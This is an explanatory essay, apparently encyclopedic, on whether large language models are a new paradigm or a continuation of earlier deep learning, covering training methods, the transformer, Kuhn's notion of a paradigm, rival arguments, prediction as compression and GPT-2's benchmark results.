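# Are Large Language Models a New Paradigm or an Extension of Earlier Deep Learning?

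## How large language models are built, and what came before them

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that takes text and computes how likely each possible continuation is. Developers first train it on a very large body of text, often trillions of words and word fragments, and then train it further to follow instructions, solve problems and operate other software. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on LLMs. LLMs are a form of deep learning, the branch of machine learning that uses neural networks with many layers and that became the dominant approach to image and speech recognition in the years after 2012.

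Researchers disagree about whether LLMs are a new paradigm or the methods of earlier deep learning applied at a much larger scale. A separate dispute is over whether such systems will keep improving or reach a limit.

### Neural networks, weights and loss

A neural network is a mathematical function with very many adjustable numbers, called weights. It consists of layers of simple units. Each unit takes the numbers from the layer below, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products and applies a rule to the sum, usually one that keeps positive sums and replaces negative ones with zero. LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015), in a review of deep learning for *Nature*, compared the weights to knobs. A typical network of that time already had hundreds of millions of weights, far too many to set by hand.

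Training sets them instead. A training program feeds the network an example, compares the output with the desired one and computes the loss, a single number that is large when the output is far off. It then works out the gradient, which for each weight is the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight rose slightly, and moves every weight a small step the other way:

new weight = old weight − step size × gradient

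Suppose that raising one weight by 0.001 would raise the loss by 0.002. The gradient for that weight is 2, and gradient descent with a step size of 0.01 lowers the weight by 0.02. Backpropagation, an application of the chain rule from calculus, computes the gradients for all the weights by working backwards from the output. The training program averages them over a small batch of examples, takes a step, and goes on to the next batch until the loss stops falling. Developers then measure the network on a test set of examples not used in training, because a network can do well on its training examples by memorising them.

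In the late 1990s most researchers expected gradient descent to get stuck at poor settings of the weights. This turned out to be rare in large networks, as LeCun and colleagues reported. LLMs are also trained with gradient descent, though some details have changed.

### Deep learning from 2012 to 2018: one network for one task

The result that convinced the field came from a 2012 image-recognition contest. Entrants had to sort photographs into 1,000 categories, and an answer counted as correct if the right category was among the system's top five guesses. A network now known as AlexNet got 15.3% of the test images wrong, against 26.2% for the runner-up. In a new prologue to the reprint of their original paper, *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton (2017) recall that most vision researchers had until then believed in designing such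 systems by hand, from a detailed understanding of the task.

AlexNet learned from 1.2 million images that paid workers had labelled one by one. It had 60 million weights in eight layers, five of them convolutional, meaning they apply the same small set of weights at every position in the image. This design builds in the assumptions that neighbouring pixels are related and that a pattern such as an edge can appear anywhere. The last layer had 1,000 outputs, one for each category, so the trained network could only sort photographs into those categories. Anyone who wanted to detect pedestrians had to collect new labels, replace at least the output layer and train again.

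Krizhevsky and colleagues wrote in that paper that all their experiments suggested the results would improve with nothing more than faster processors and bigger datasets, so the belief in scale is older than LLMs. Their prologue describes AlexNet's effect on computer vision as a "paradigm shift", so the field had already used the term for the move from hand-designed features to learned ones before the dispute over LLMs.

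Researchers in these years mostly used recurrent neural networks for text, which read one word at a time and carry forward a list of numbers that represents what they have read so far. Simple versions learned badly from long passages because the gradient shrinks towards zero or grows out of control as it passes back through many steps. The long short-term memory network, or LSTM, which Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber introduced in 1997, eased the problem with a memory cell that copies its value from each step to the next and learned gates that control when it is cleared. A translation system of 2015 might use one such network to read the English sentence and another to write the French one. It learned from pairs of translated sentences and could only translate. At the time, LeCun and colleagues thought that training first on unlabelled data was necessary only where labels were scarce,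 although they expected learning without labels to matter far more in the long run.

### Predicting the next token

An LLM is first trained on unlabelled text. A tokenizer splits the text into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks, and the network learns to predict the next token at every position. *N-gram Language Models* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) illustrates the task with a sentence about the water of Walden Pond that breaks off after "so beautifully", where "blue", "green" and "clear" are likely continuations but "refrigerator" is not. The network outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary. To generate text, the surrounding software picks a token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the network again.

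Xiao and Zhu (2026), in *Foundations of Large Language Models*, trace the task of predicting the next piece of text to Claude Shannon, who in 1951 estimated how well one can guess the next letter of an English text from the letters before it. For decades afterwards the standard tool was the n-gram model, which counts how often short sequences of words occur. It can use only a few preceding words, because the number of possible sequences grows so quickly with length. A vocabulary of 37,000 tokens allows about 50 trillion sequences of three, most of which never occur in any corpus. An n-gram model also treats "Tuesday" and "Wednesday" as unrelated symbols, so its counts for one don't help it predict the other. Neural language models, which Yoshua Bengio and colleagues made well known in 2003, represent each word as a list of numbers. They learn similar lists for words that occur in similar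 places, so what they learn about one word also applies to similar words.

For language models the loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the token that really came next:

loss = −(1/m) × [log p(x₁ | x₀) + log p(x₂ | x₀, x₁) + … + log p(xₘ | x₀, …, xₘ₋₁)]

Here x₀ marks the start of the text, x₁ to xₘ are its tokens, p(x₂ | x₀, x₁) is the probability of the second token given what precedes it, and log is the natural logarithm. If the network gives the right token a probability of 0.25, the loss is −log 0.25, or 1.39. It would be 4.61 for a probability of 0.01 and 0 for a probability of 1.

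Researchers often convert the loss into perplexity by raising e, about 2.718, to the power of the loss. A loss of 1.39 gives a perplexity of 4, which means that the network is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. A model that had learned nothing and spread its probability evenly over 37,000 tokens would have a perplexity of 37,000 and a loss of 10.5. Researchers can use perplexity to compare an LSTM with a newer network as long as both use the same tokens and test text. According to Skeptric's *Measuring a Language Model*, perplexity tracks performance on practical tasks in some settings but not in others.

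### The transformer

Nearly all current LLMs use a network design called the transformer, which Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues developed at Google for machine translation and described in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017). Its central operation is attention. In a sentence that begins "The keys to the old cabinet in the hall", the next word should be "are" and not "is" because the subject is "keys", eight words back. An attention layer computes three lists of numbers for every position in the text: a query, a key and a value. It compares the query at the current position with the keys at all the positions it may use, turns the results into weights that add up to one, and returns the weighted average of the values. Training can thus lead to a large weight on "keys" and small ones on "cabinet" and "hall". In matrix form, the operation is softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V, where d is the length of each query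 and key, and softmax turns the comparisons into weights. A transformer runs several of these operations side by side in each layer and stacks many layers.

Attention also makes better use of graphics processors (GPUs), which are fast because they do thousands of multiplications at once. An LSTM must process words in order, so a thousand words take a thousand consecutive steps and leave the GPU partly idle. An attention layer processes all thousand positions together. During training the whole text is already available, and a mask hides later tokens from each position so that the network cannot copy the token it is meant to predict. When the model writes, it still has to produce one token at a time. Vaswani and colleagues trained their smaller model in twelve hours on eight GPUs, and their larger one beat the best earlier English–German translation system with about 30% of the computation.

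Attention has to compare every position with every other, so the work grows with the square of the text's length, and a text of a million tokens involves about a trillion pairs. Much recent engineering goes into reducing this work. *DeepSeek-V4* (DeepSeek-AI, 2026) compresses what the attention layers store and, at a million tokens, needs 27% of the computation per token that its predecessor needed. The model is still a transformer, with 1.6 trillion weights, of which it uses 49 billion for any one token.

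The transformers of 2017 were still trained in the older way, with a separate model for each language pair. One learned to translate English into German from 4.5 million sentence pairs, and another learned to translate English into French from a different set. LLMs use the same design and differ mostly in how developers train them.

### Today's training stages

Companies publish little about how they train their best models, so open projects give the clearest view of the process. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) released the data, code and intermediate versions for a model with 32 billion weights. The whole run took about 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 GPUs, whereas AlexNet had needed less than a week on two GPUs. At $2 per GPU-hour, the Olmo 3 run would cost $2.75 million.

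| Stage of Olmo 3 (32 billion weights) | Training material | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 5.5 trillion tokens, mostly from the web, with scientific papers | about 45 days |
| Midtraining | 100 billion tokens of selected code, mathematics, questions and answers | about 1.5 days |
| Long-context extension | 100 billion tokens, including many long documents | about 1 day |
| Fine-tuning, preference tuning, reinforcement learning | worked answers, pairs of better and worse answers, problems to solve | about 9 days |

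Pretraining takes up most of the training time and produces a base model, which learns to predict the next token in a broad corpus. The machine-learning author Sebastian Raschka explains that a base model can answer some questions, but it is trained to continue text and does not reliably treat a prompt as a request. It may well follow a question with more questions.

Midtraining is a newer addition. Singhal, Jennings and colleagues (2026), in *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training*, say that leading models now generally include it. To prepare a model for the training that follows, their version, at the chipmaker NVIDIA, uses hundreds of billions of tokens of software projects, records of code changes and a small share of transcripts of a model using tools. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) cites an experiment in which one recipe for reinforcement learning greatly improved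 the reasoning of Qwen, a Chinese family of models, but failed on Meta's Llama. The *Guide* attributes the difference to midtraining, which had already taught Qwen to check and correct its own work.

Fine-tuning on instructions comes next. The model trains on conversations that show how an assistant should respond, with the same loss as before, but only the assistant's tokens count towards it. In *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe for the later stages, 27.0 billion of the 44.5 billion fine-tuning tokens count towards the loss. The rest, such as users' messages and the output of tools, serve as context. Many recipes, including Olmo 3's, then add preference tuning, in which the model learns from pairs of answers to favour the better one.

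The earlier stages train the model on finished text. In reinforcement learning the model writes its own answers, a program or another model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. For mathematics and code, the score can come from an automatic check. DeepSeek-AI trains a separate specialist this way for each of several fields, including mathematics, coding and tool use. It then trains a single model to match the specialists' token probabilities on text that the single model writes. It is hard to tell from finished models how much the stages after pretraining add. Olmo 3.1 Think, a version with a longer run of reinforcement learning, scored 78.1% on the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics contest for school students. The previous generation's instruction-following model of the same size had scored 0.9%, but the Olmo team had changed the data at every stage, including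 pretraining.

The last component is the harness, software outside the network that manages the model's memory, tools and repeated calls. Developers add it because an LLM outputs only tokens. If the model writes a request to run a program, the harness runs the program and adds the output to the text, and the model continues from there. This loop can go on for hours. A model can work well in one harness and badly in another, and Singhal and colleagues found that midtraining made their two models more robust to changes of harness.

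### Ability in December 2026

As of December 2026, the strongest public models come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. They work as agents, alone or in large teams, and often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Many benchmarks that were hard in 2025 are largely solved, and AI has helped settle famous open problems in mathematics. The models can still produce fluent but false statements.

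Xiao and Zhu see "a new paradigm" in the move from training specialised systems on labelled data to adapting one pretrained model for many purposes. In *The Deep Learning Revolution in AI*, Lappin (2025) counts LLMs as the second phase of a single revolution that began with recurrent and convolutional networks and continued with the transformer.

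## What "a new paradigm" can mean

Lappin agrees with Xiao and Zhu about how LLMs work, so their disagreement is partly about the word "paradigm". The term comes from *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), by the historian of science Thomas Kuhn. For Kuhn, a paradigm is what the members of a scientific field share: methods, standards for judging results, and exemplars, which are model solutions that newcomers learn to imitate. Most research is "normal science", which works out the details of the paradigm. When problems that the paradigm cannot solve accumulate, the field enters a crisis and may move to a new paradigm, as astronomy did after Copernicus.

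### Kuhn's scheme and machine learning

In *The Paradigm Shifts in Artificial Intelligence*, Dhar (2023) divides the history of AI along these lines. Expert systems, which dominated from the 1960s to the late 1980s, applied rules that engineers had drawn out of human specialists, which could take years. Machine learning derived the rules from data, but people still had to turn every medical image or doctor's note into a list of features. Deep learning worked directly from the raw image or text. Dhar calls the period of pretrained models "general intelligence". Each change relieved a bottleneck in the previous approach, and these bottlenecks are the closest this history comes to a Kuhnian crisis.

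Kuhn's account fits AI only loosely, though, because it describes scientists who share standards, which AI researchers often don't. *How should we evaluate progress in AI?*, an essay on the site Meaningness, lists science, engineering, mathematics, philosophy, design and spectacle as the sources from which the field has borrowed its criteria. A program can succeed as engineering without explaining anything about intelligence.

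A new approach can replace an old one that is still improving. This happened in machine translation, where neural networks replaced the statistical systems of the 2000s. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (Saphra, Fleisig and colleagues, 2023) recounts that researchers had built a neural language model into a translation system by 2006, but the idea gained little ground for almost a decade. It spread after graphics processors became powerful enough to train such networks quickly. The computer scientist Sara Hooker uses the term "hardware lottery" for the way available chips help determine which ideas succeed.

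Kuhn also argued that rival paradigms lack a common measure. Rival machine-learning systems usually do share a test, but it may favour one side. Translation researchers relied on BLEU, a score based on the short word sequences that a system's output shares with a human translation. Critics noticed early on that BLEU might score systems that worked by looking up phrases too highly.

In Dhar's scheme, how large a paradigm change looks depends on which part of the paradigm one compares. The exemplar of deep learning is a deep neural network, and the exemplar of "general intelligence" is a pretrained deep neural network. This is the smallest change in the series if one compares only exemplars, and Dhar bases the argument for its importance on what people can do with pretrained networks.

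### Five senses and their tests

People who call LLMs a new paradigm mean at least five different things, and evidence for one may be irrelevant to another.

| Sense of "new paradigm" | Yes, if | No, if |
|---|---|---|
| New method | LLMs depend on an architecture, objective or training procedure that earlier deep learning lacked | all the main components were already in use and only the quantities changed |
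| New research practice | researchers work on different problems and take different things for granted | they ask the same questions about larger networks |
| New kind of use | one model performs many tasks for which nobody specifically trained it | each new task still needs its own data and training |
| Jump in capability | results rise well above the line that earlier progress predicted | results lie on that line |
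| Sufficient route to human-level intelligence | more data, computation and refinement are enough to match people at all intellectual tasks | some ability stays out of reach until developers add a different kind of component |

The *kind of use* is the easiest to check. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines general-purpose AI this way, as systems that can perform a variety of tasks rather than one specialised function. That definition covers more than LLMs, since it also includes models that predict the structure of many classes of molecules.

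*Language and Thought* (2025) claims a *jump in capability* from neural networks that had to develop all their abstractions themselves, which have not so far reached the general reasoning that LLMs show. Its explanation is that text already contains abstractions people have worked out, so the network has much less to do. Testing this claim requires choosing a measure of capability and a trend line for earlier progress, and different choices can give different answers.

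The result of the *method* test depends on how broadly "method" is defined. A broad definition treats all deep learning since the 1980s as one method, gradient descent on a layered network, while a narrow one counts every revised attention layer as a new method. The most useful definition probably counts a method as new if a practitioner would have to learn something new to build the system.

The *sufficient route* test is the hardest to settle because a failure today may disappear with the next model, and people can argue about whether a harness or a calculator counts as a different kind of component. This sense of "new paradigm" also has the most money invested in it. In *Language Is Not All You Need*, the cognitive scientist Tenenbaum (2026) describes current investment as a bet that superhuman AI could emerge from learning patterns in language at sufficient scale.

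### The same tests on the move to deep learning

One way to check these tests is to apply them to the change from statistical machine learning to deep learning around 2012, which most researchers accept as a paradigm shift.

It did not bring much *new method*. The computer scientist Boaz Barak, in *The uneasy relationship between deep learning and (classical) statistics*, points out that the mathematics and code are nearly identical. Both approaches look for the function f that minimises

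L(f) + R(f)

where L is the loss and R is an optional penalty that favours simpler functions. The mathematician Augustin-Louis Cauchy described gradient descent in 1847. Convolutional networks already existed in 1992, when Stuart Geman, Elie Bienenstock and René Doursat argued that neural networks of the current type were largely inadequate for difficult problems in perception. They thought that engineers would have to build the important properties in by hand.

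They were wrong, and Barak thinks this is because the same equations describe a very different process at large scale. In many classical problems, reducing the error to ε takes about k/ε² examples, where k depends on the problem, so halving the error takes four times as much data. Mixing data from different sources tends to make the fit harder. Barak thinks deep learning is more like teaching mathematics to a student, who benefits from varied exercises and can use what they have learned on other problems. Whether this counts as a new method depends on whether one compares the equations or the behaviour.

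The *research practice* clearly changed, because researchers gave up mathematical guarantees and stopped designing features by hand. AlexNet also brought a *jump in capability*, with an error rate about eleven percentage points below the runner-up's. The *kind of use* changed little, since each network still did one task. Nobody in 2012 could have said whether deep learning was a *sufficient route* to human-level intelligence, and the LLMs that might answer that question are also deep networks.

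So a change that the field regards as a paradigm shift clearly passes only two of the five tests. Old components alone therefore cannot show that LLMs are nothing new.

### Raffel's case for a new research practice

Raffel (2023) argued in *A New Alchemy* that work on LLMs had become its own field, "language model development". To make this case, he wrote down what researchers in each field assume and which problems they consider important.

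| | Deep learning | Language model development |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture and objective | researchers look for better ones | basically fixed |
| A new task | train the whole system for it | prompt an existing model and avoid changing its weights |
| Scale | bigger models and datasets should help, but efficient design matters too | more computation in training gives better results |
| Cost of performing a task | a concern in designing the model | mostly irrelevant, or a matter for better hardware |
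| Main problems | architecture, objective, optimisation, and how to scale them up | prompting, efficient running, following instructions, preventing harm, connecting models to other systems |

According to Raffel, the transformer made the change possible. It worked on so many problems, and improved so predictably with scale, that researchers could largely stop worrying about network design. They turned to studying what the trained model could do.

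Raffel, who had started a PhD in 2012, saw a parallel with that period. Researchers in statistical machine learning valued guarantees such as convexity, which ensures that training can't get stuck at a solution that is only locally best. Deep learning offered almost no such guarantees but won because it produced better results. At Raffel's first conference talk, an audience member objected to "convoluted" neural networks and suggested something simpler. Raffel had tried simpler models, and they did significantly worse. In a 2017 award speech, Ali Rahimi compared deep learning to alchemy because it had produced effective techniques by trial and error but lacked rigour.

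By 2023 Raffel was among the doubters. He and his co-workers had written a paper to show that fine-tuning a small specialised model was cheaper and better than putting worked examples into a large model's prompt, but people kept writing prompts. This made him cringe, though he also suspected they were not entirely wrong, since other researchers were making LLMs cheaper at the same time.

This is one researcher's description of habits, supported by signs such as a new conference and new teaching materials. Raffel also concedes that some of the assumptions may have commercial origins. Many of the best models were available only through a paid interface, so outsiders could not change the weights.

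Some entries in the table are out of date. The objective is no longer fixed when models are trained with reinforcement learning, and DeepSeek-AI has reworked the attention layers. The companies that build the models are thus working again on problems from the deep-learning column. The other column is still a good description of the work of people who only use the models.

### Dhar's case for a new kind of use

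According to Dhar, LLMs are new in that they don't need separate training for each task. A hospital that wanted to predict pneumonia used to train a model on its own cases, and that model might not work at another hospital nearby. A pretrained model combines what people have written about pneumonia with what they have written about other diseases, places and circumstances, and users can apply it to questions that nobody anticipated during training. This changes AI from an application into a general-purpose technology that people use to build applications.

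Economists call inventions such as electricity "general-purpose technologies", and Dhar applies three criteria for them that Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg proposed in 1995. The technology must serve as an input to many industries, have room for improvement, and make research and development in those industries more productive. Dhar considers the first two more or less met. The third may take a long time, just as factories took decades to benefit from electricity because they first had to replace their motors, change their layout and retrain their workers.

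Dhar's argument is strong on the *kind of use*, since anyone can verify that one model translates, summarises and writes code. It is weaker as a forecast about the economy, and it does not establish a *jump in capability*, although the paper's revisions include a small example of fast progress. The 2023 version reported that ChatGPT misread the sentence "the trophy wouldn't fit into the suitcase because it was too small", taking "it" to be the trophy. In the later journal version, Dhar added that newer versions of ChatGPT interpreted it correctly.

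### The case for continuity

In *AI as Normal Technology*, the best-known argument on the other side, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) also compare AI to electricity. They call electricity and the internet "normal" technologies, even though both transformed society, and expect AI to be another. They describe progress in AI methods as a "ladder of generality", in which each rung builds on those below and reduces the effort of getting a computer to do something new. Machine learning was one rung, because programmers could collect examples instead of working out the logic of each task. LLMs are another, because for many tasks a description is now enough.

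On this view, Dhar describes LLMs correctly but mistakes the latest rung of a ladder for the start of a new one. But the metaphor leaves open how far apart the rungs are, so someone who thinks the step to LLMs was larger than all the earlier steps combined can accept it and still call LLMs a new paradigm.

In *First Tragedy, then Parse*, Saphra and colleagues base their argument for continuity on a precedent. In a 2005 keynote, Franz Och, a translation researcher at Google, showed a chart of accuracy rising steadily with the amount of training text. The final system was trained on well over a trillion words using more than a thousand processor cores, and it beat the best previous results by a margin that researchers had thought impossible. Established academics panicked, and PhD students saw their dissertations become irrelevant. The paper describes the years that followed as the first era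 of large language models.

Those models were n-gram models, and they could grow so large for a reason that still applies. To translate a foreign sentence x, the system looked for the English sentence y that maximised

P(y) × P(x | y)

P(x | y) is the probability of x as a translation of y, and estimating it requires pairs of translated sentences, which are scarce. P(y) measures how likely y is as a piece of English, and it can be estimated from any English text. By 2007, Google's team had trained its model of P(y) on 2 trillion tokens, more than a third of what Olmo 3 used for pretraining 18 years later. The returns were logarithmic, with each doubling of the data adding about the same amount to the translation score. Saphra and colleagues see a strikingly similar relation between data and performance in modern LLMs.

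Companies with large computers won most of the contests for translation into English until 2013, when an academic group won with modest hardware and more efficient software. Methods that used grammar or meaning helped when data was scarce, but Google's statistical system was still a table of phrases when the company retired it. Neural translation then won the field's annual contests within about two years, and Google Translate switched to it in 2016.

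This precedent shows that unlabelled text, enormous scale, steady gains and professional despair all predate ChatGPT. It is a much weaker objection to Dhar's argument, because the language model of 2007 was a component that scored whether a translation sounded like English, and nobody could ask it to summarise a contract.

Some experimental evidence supports continuity of *method*. Barak and co-workers joined the early layers of an image network trained without labels to the late layers of one trained with them. The hybrid lost little performance, which suggests that the two kinds of training had produced similar internal representations. Barak considers it partly a historical accident that deep learning had its breakthrough with labelled images, and can imagine a history in which it began with unlabelled text. The Stanford group Hazy Research (2023) saw an early break in the move to training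 on unlabelled data, which it called a "massive leap forward". It described the most recent gains, which came from human feedback and collections of instructions, as "downright classical".

Historical accounts divide in the same way. LeCun (2026) treats the transformer as one episode in a history that also includes the networks behind automatic emergency braking, whereas Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google, in *Transformers*, dates the start of modern AI to around 2021. In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2024) find that disputes over what LLMs understand echo much older ones over neural networks as models of the mind.

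The vocabulary can make the field look more continuous than it is. Zhu and Rzeszotarski (2024), in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LMs*, liken the term "language model" to the Ship of Theseus, which kept its name while its planks were replaced one by one. They searched 7,650 papers from ten major conferences on language processing between 2020 and 2023. The share that mentioned language models rose from 35% to 84%. They also counted which models the papers named:

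| Share of all model names | Late 2020 | Late 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| BERT and its descendants | 55% | 25% |
| GPT family | 5% | 30% |
| Recurrent networks | 20% | 2% |
| Convolutional networks | 6% | 1% |

BERT, which Google released in 2018, fills in missing words using the text on both sides, and researchers usually fine-tuned it for each task. So a typical statement about "language models" from 2020 is about a different kind of system from the chatbots of 2023. But in the papers that mentioned language models least, BERT and its descendants still made up more than 40% of the model names in late 2023. Zhu and Rzeszotarski warn that a finding about the newest models may not hold for the older ones that other researchers still use and also call "language models".

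### Is it new, and will it plateau?

People often merge the question of whether LLMs are a new paradigm, which concerns their relation to the past, with the question of whether they will plateau, meaning that they stop improving even as developers keep adding data and computation. When OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many users in 2025, interest in Narayanan and Kapoor's essay surged. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they called this strange and suggested that readers persuaded by GPT-5's shortcomings might not have understood the thesis, which does not depend on any one model being weak.

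Whether a method is new does not determine how long it will keep improving. Chips improved for six decades as transistors shrank, while a new method can stall early. A method can also be overtaken while it is still improving, as statistical translation was. Gary Marcus's warning that deep learning was hitting a wall is about a plateau, so even if it were correct, it would not settle whether large language models are a new paradigm.

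All four combinations of answers have defenders, though none of them fits its box perfectly.

Dhar thinks the field is in the "early innings" of a new paradigm, and he sees no obvious limits on data, model size or computation. But he thinks larger models alone are unlikely to explain several basic aspects of intelligence. In 2023 he expected the current paradigm to "give way" to another, but in the journal version he says only that it will "accommodate" others.

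*New, but limited.* Tenenbaum writes that LLMs have "upended" the slow, steady progress that AI and cognitive science had been making together. He doubts that language is enough and would combine it with probabilistic programs, which represent uncertain knowledge as code, and Bayesian models of how people think. He does not say when LLMs will stop improving.

One view is that large language models are not a new paradigm and share the limits of earlier deep learning. François Chollet's textbook *Deep Learning with Python* compares deep-learning models to a static database, good at recognising or generating patterns close to their training data but inherently poor at adapting. An image classifier trained on photographs that included leopards but no sofas will label a leopard-print sofa a leopard. The book extends this criticism to the largest generative models. If the criticism is right, more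 data widens the range of inputs a model can handle without giving it the ability to adapt.

Narayanan and Kapoor stress the continuity between AI's past and future but still expect it to transform the economy. They think this will take decades, because applications and adoption take much longer than new methods. *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, discusses an interview in which Narayanan describes how AI will come to automate a broad range of human work. The post objects to the label "normal" because a world in which that had happened would be highly abnormal.

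## Pretraining on unlabelled text

Both sides of the dispute appeal to pretraining. Dhar's single model for many tasks depends on it, while defenders of continuity can point out that researchers pretrained neural networks long before LLMs. The argument that pretraining changed what machines can do has four premises:

1. Varied text contains demonstrations of many tasks, such as translation and arithmetic.
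2. A model has to learn these tasks to predict the text well.
3. Unlabelled text is so plentiful that hand labelling no longer limits how much a model can learn.
4. What a model learns by predicting text is useful for other purposes.

Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, made the argument in much this form when they introduced OpenAI's GPT-2.

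### Tasks in ordinary text

Radford and colleagues found many translations in their training text that had been written for human readers. In one, a man who hates the word "perfume" says it is somewhat better in French: "parfum". A model that has learned only which English words are common might give "parfum" a probability of 0.001, for a loss of 6.9 on that word. A model that has learned some French vocabulary might give it 0.5, for a loss of 0.7. Gradient descent moves the weights towards the second model, even though nobody has specified translation as a task.

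Sums work the same way. Suppose a web page contains "17 + 25 = 42". A model that has learned only that a two-digit number comes next can at best spread its probability evenly over the 90 candidates, which gives a loss of 4.5 nats. It could memorise common sums, but there are 810,000 ordered pairs of three-digit numbers, and a general procedure for addition takes far fewer weights than a list of all their sums.

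The best-known example comes from Ilya Sutskever, a co-author of the AlexNet paper who was then OpenAI's chief scientist. In a conversation with Nvidia's Jensen Huang, transcribed in *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever* (2023), he imagines a detective novel with a complicated plot. On the last page, the detective is about to name the culprit, and the model must predict the next word. Word frequencies are little help here, because all the suspects' names have appeared throughout the book. A model that predicts the name reliably must have made some use of the clues.

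The example also shows where the argument is weak. With five equally likely suspects, guessing the culprit gives a loss of 1.6 on one token. If the novel has 100,000 tokens, solving the crime lowers the average loss by only 0.000016. Spelling, grammar and stock phrases affect the average far more, so a model can reach a low loss without being able to solve the crime, although perfect prediction would require it. The model can also improve its guesses by learning simple patterns, such as novelists' habit of avoiding the most obvious suspect.

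Radford and colleagues' more formal version has the same gap. They describe a task as estimating p(output | input, task), where all three parts can be written as text, for example as an instruction to translate into French, an English sentence and its French translation. Supervised training counts the loss only on the French sentence, while language modelling counts it on the whole sequence. A model that predicts every part as well as possible therefore also translates as well as possible. Whether training reaches that optimum is an empirical question. In their preliminary experiments, large models learned several tasks this way, but much more slowly than with direct supervision.

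Machine-learning systems of the time needed hundreds or thousands of examples to generalise well. For a system meant to generalise across tasks, each task with its dataset is a single example, and the two most ambitious earlier projects had combined 10 and 17 of them. Building hundreds more datasets by hand looked hopeless. Unlabelled text from the web removed that obstacle, though people still had to do some of the sorting. Raw web scrapes contained so much unintelligible material that OpenAI kept only pages that Reddit users had linked to in posts scoring at least three points from other users.

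### Prediction as compression

Sutskever had a more general reason to expect a model to learn so much from prediction. Prediction is mathematically equivalent to compression, and he argued that a program has to find the hidden structure in data to compress it very well.

A compressor saves space by using short codes for likely text and long codes for unlikely text. The ideal code for a token with probability p has −log₂ p bits, which is 2 bits for a probability of 0.25 and 6.6 bits for 0.01. Arithmetic coding comes very close to this ideal. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the method with the string "AIXI". The coder starts with the interval from 0 to 1. The model gives "A" a probability of 0.45, so the coder keeps the part from 0 to 0.45. After "A", the model gives "I" a probability of 0.6, so the coder keeps the 60% of that interval assigned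 to "I", from 0.09 to 0.36. After the last token, the coder stores a binary number that identifies the final interval. A decoder with the same model can repeat the divisions and recover the text.

The width of the last interval is the probability the model gave the whole text, so the number of bits is about the sum of −log₂ p over the tokens. Apart from the base of the logarithm, this is the training loss multiplied by the number of tokens, so halving the loss halves the size of the compressed file. Using a neural network for this is also older than LLMs. *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (2026) describes a text compressor that Jürgen Schmidhuber and Stefan Heil built in 1996 from a network that predicted the next character.

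A compressor can also be used as a language model. If adding a certain token to a text makes the compressed file three bits longer, one can assign that token a probability of 2⁻³, or one eighth. *Language Modeling is Monotone Compression* (2026) gives a more exact construction that takes whole continuations into account, though it works only for compressors that preserve the ordering of texts. Even gzip, the ordinary file compressor, is therefore a language model of a sort. Nobody thinks gzip understands English, so the equivalence alone cannot show that LLMs do. Sutskever's argument also depends on the claim that it is impossible to compress text as well as LLMs do without learning how the text came about.

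He tried to explain why this should help with other tasks in a talk transcribed in *On Ilya Sutskever's "A Theory of Unsupervised Learning"*. Let X be a large unlabelled dataset, Y the data for the task of interest, and C the compressed size. For a good compressor,

C(X and Y together) ≤ C(X) + C(Y)

The difference is the structure that X and Y share. A perfect compressor would use everything in X that helps predict Y, but it would gain nothing from X if X were random noise. It would find the shortest program that outputs the data, which no algorithm can do in general. Sutskever regards gradient descent on a large network as a practical approximation to that search. According to *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity*, the known theorems connecting prediction and compression apply to idealised systems and do not yet give guarantees for actual LLMs.

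Delétang and colleagues used Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model with 70 billion weights trained mainly on text, to compress other kinds of data. It reduced fragments of photographs to 43.4% of their original size and recorded speech to 16.4%. PNG, a format designed for images, reduced the same photograph fragments to 58.5%, and FLAC, designed for audio, reduced the speech to 30.3%. Small transformers trained only on Wikipedia made the image files larger, so next-token prediction does not always produce this ability. The figures also exclude the size of the model. Llama 2, with 7 billion weights, reduced a gigabyte of Wikipedia text to 8.9% of its size, but its weights take up 14 gigabytes, and including them would make the compressed file 14 times as large as the original.

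Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly*, tested 31 base models on recent text that the models were unlikely to have seen in training. They compared the number of bits per character each model needed to encode the text with its average score on 12 benchmarks of knowledge, coding and mathematics. The correlation was about −0.95, so scores rose almost linearly as compression improved. The result is consistent with the idea that better prediction brings broader ability, but it doesn't prove cause and effect, since more weights and better data may improve both measures.

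### GPT-2

In 2019 GPT-2 provided the first broad test of whether a model trained only to predict text could do many tasks. Its training set, WebText, contained slightly over 8 million documents, or 40 gigabytes of text. Radford and colleagues left out Wikipedia because many tests draw on it. They trained four transformers with between 117 million and 1.5 billion weights and called the largest GPT-2. They then tested the models without changing any weights.

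GPT-2 beat the best previous results on seven of eight language-modelling benchmarks, even though the earlier systems had usually trained on text from the same benchmark. Its results on practical tasks varied much more.

| Task | GPT-2 | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Resolving ambiguous pronouns (Winograd schemas) | 70.7% | best earlier system 63.7%, people over 92% |
| Predicting the last word of a passage (LAMBADA) | 63.2% | best earlier system 59.2%, people over 95% |
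| Answering questions about a document (F1 score) | 55 | people 89 |
| Summarising news (average ROUGE score) | 21.4 | three random sentences from the article 21.0, best system 32.8 |
| Translating French into English (BLEU score) | 11.5 | best system trained without translated pairs 33.5 |
| Answering trivia questions | 4.1% | systems that search documents 30–50% |

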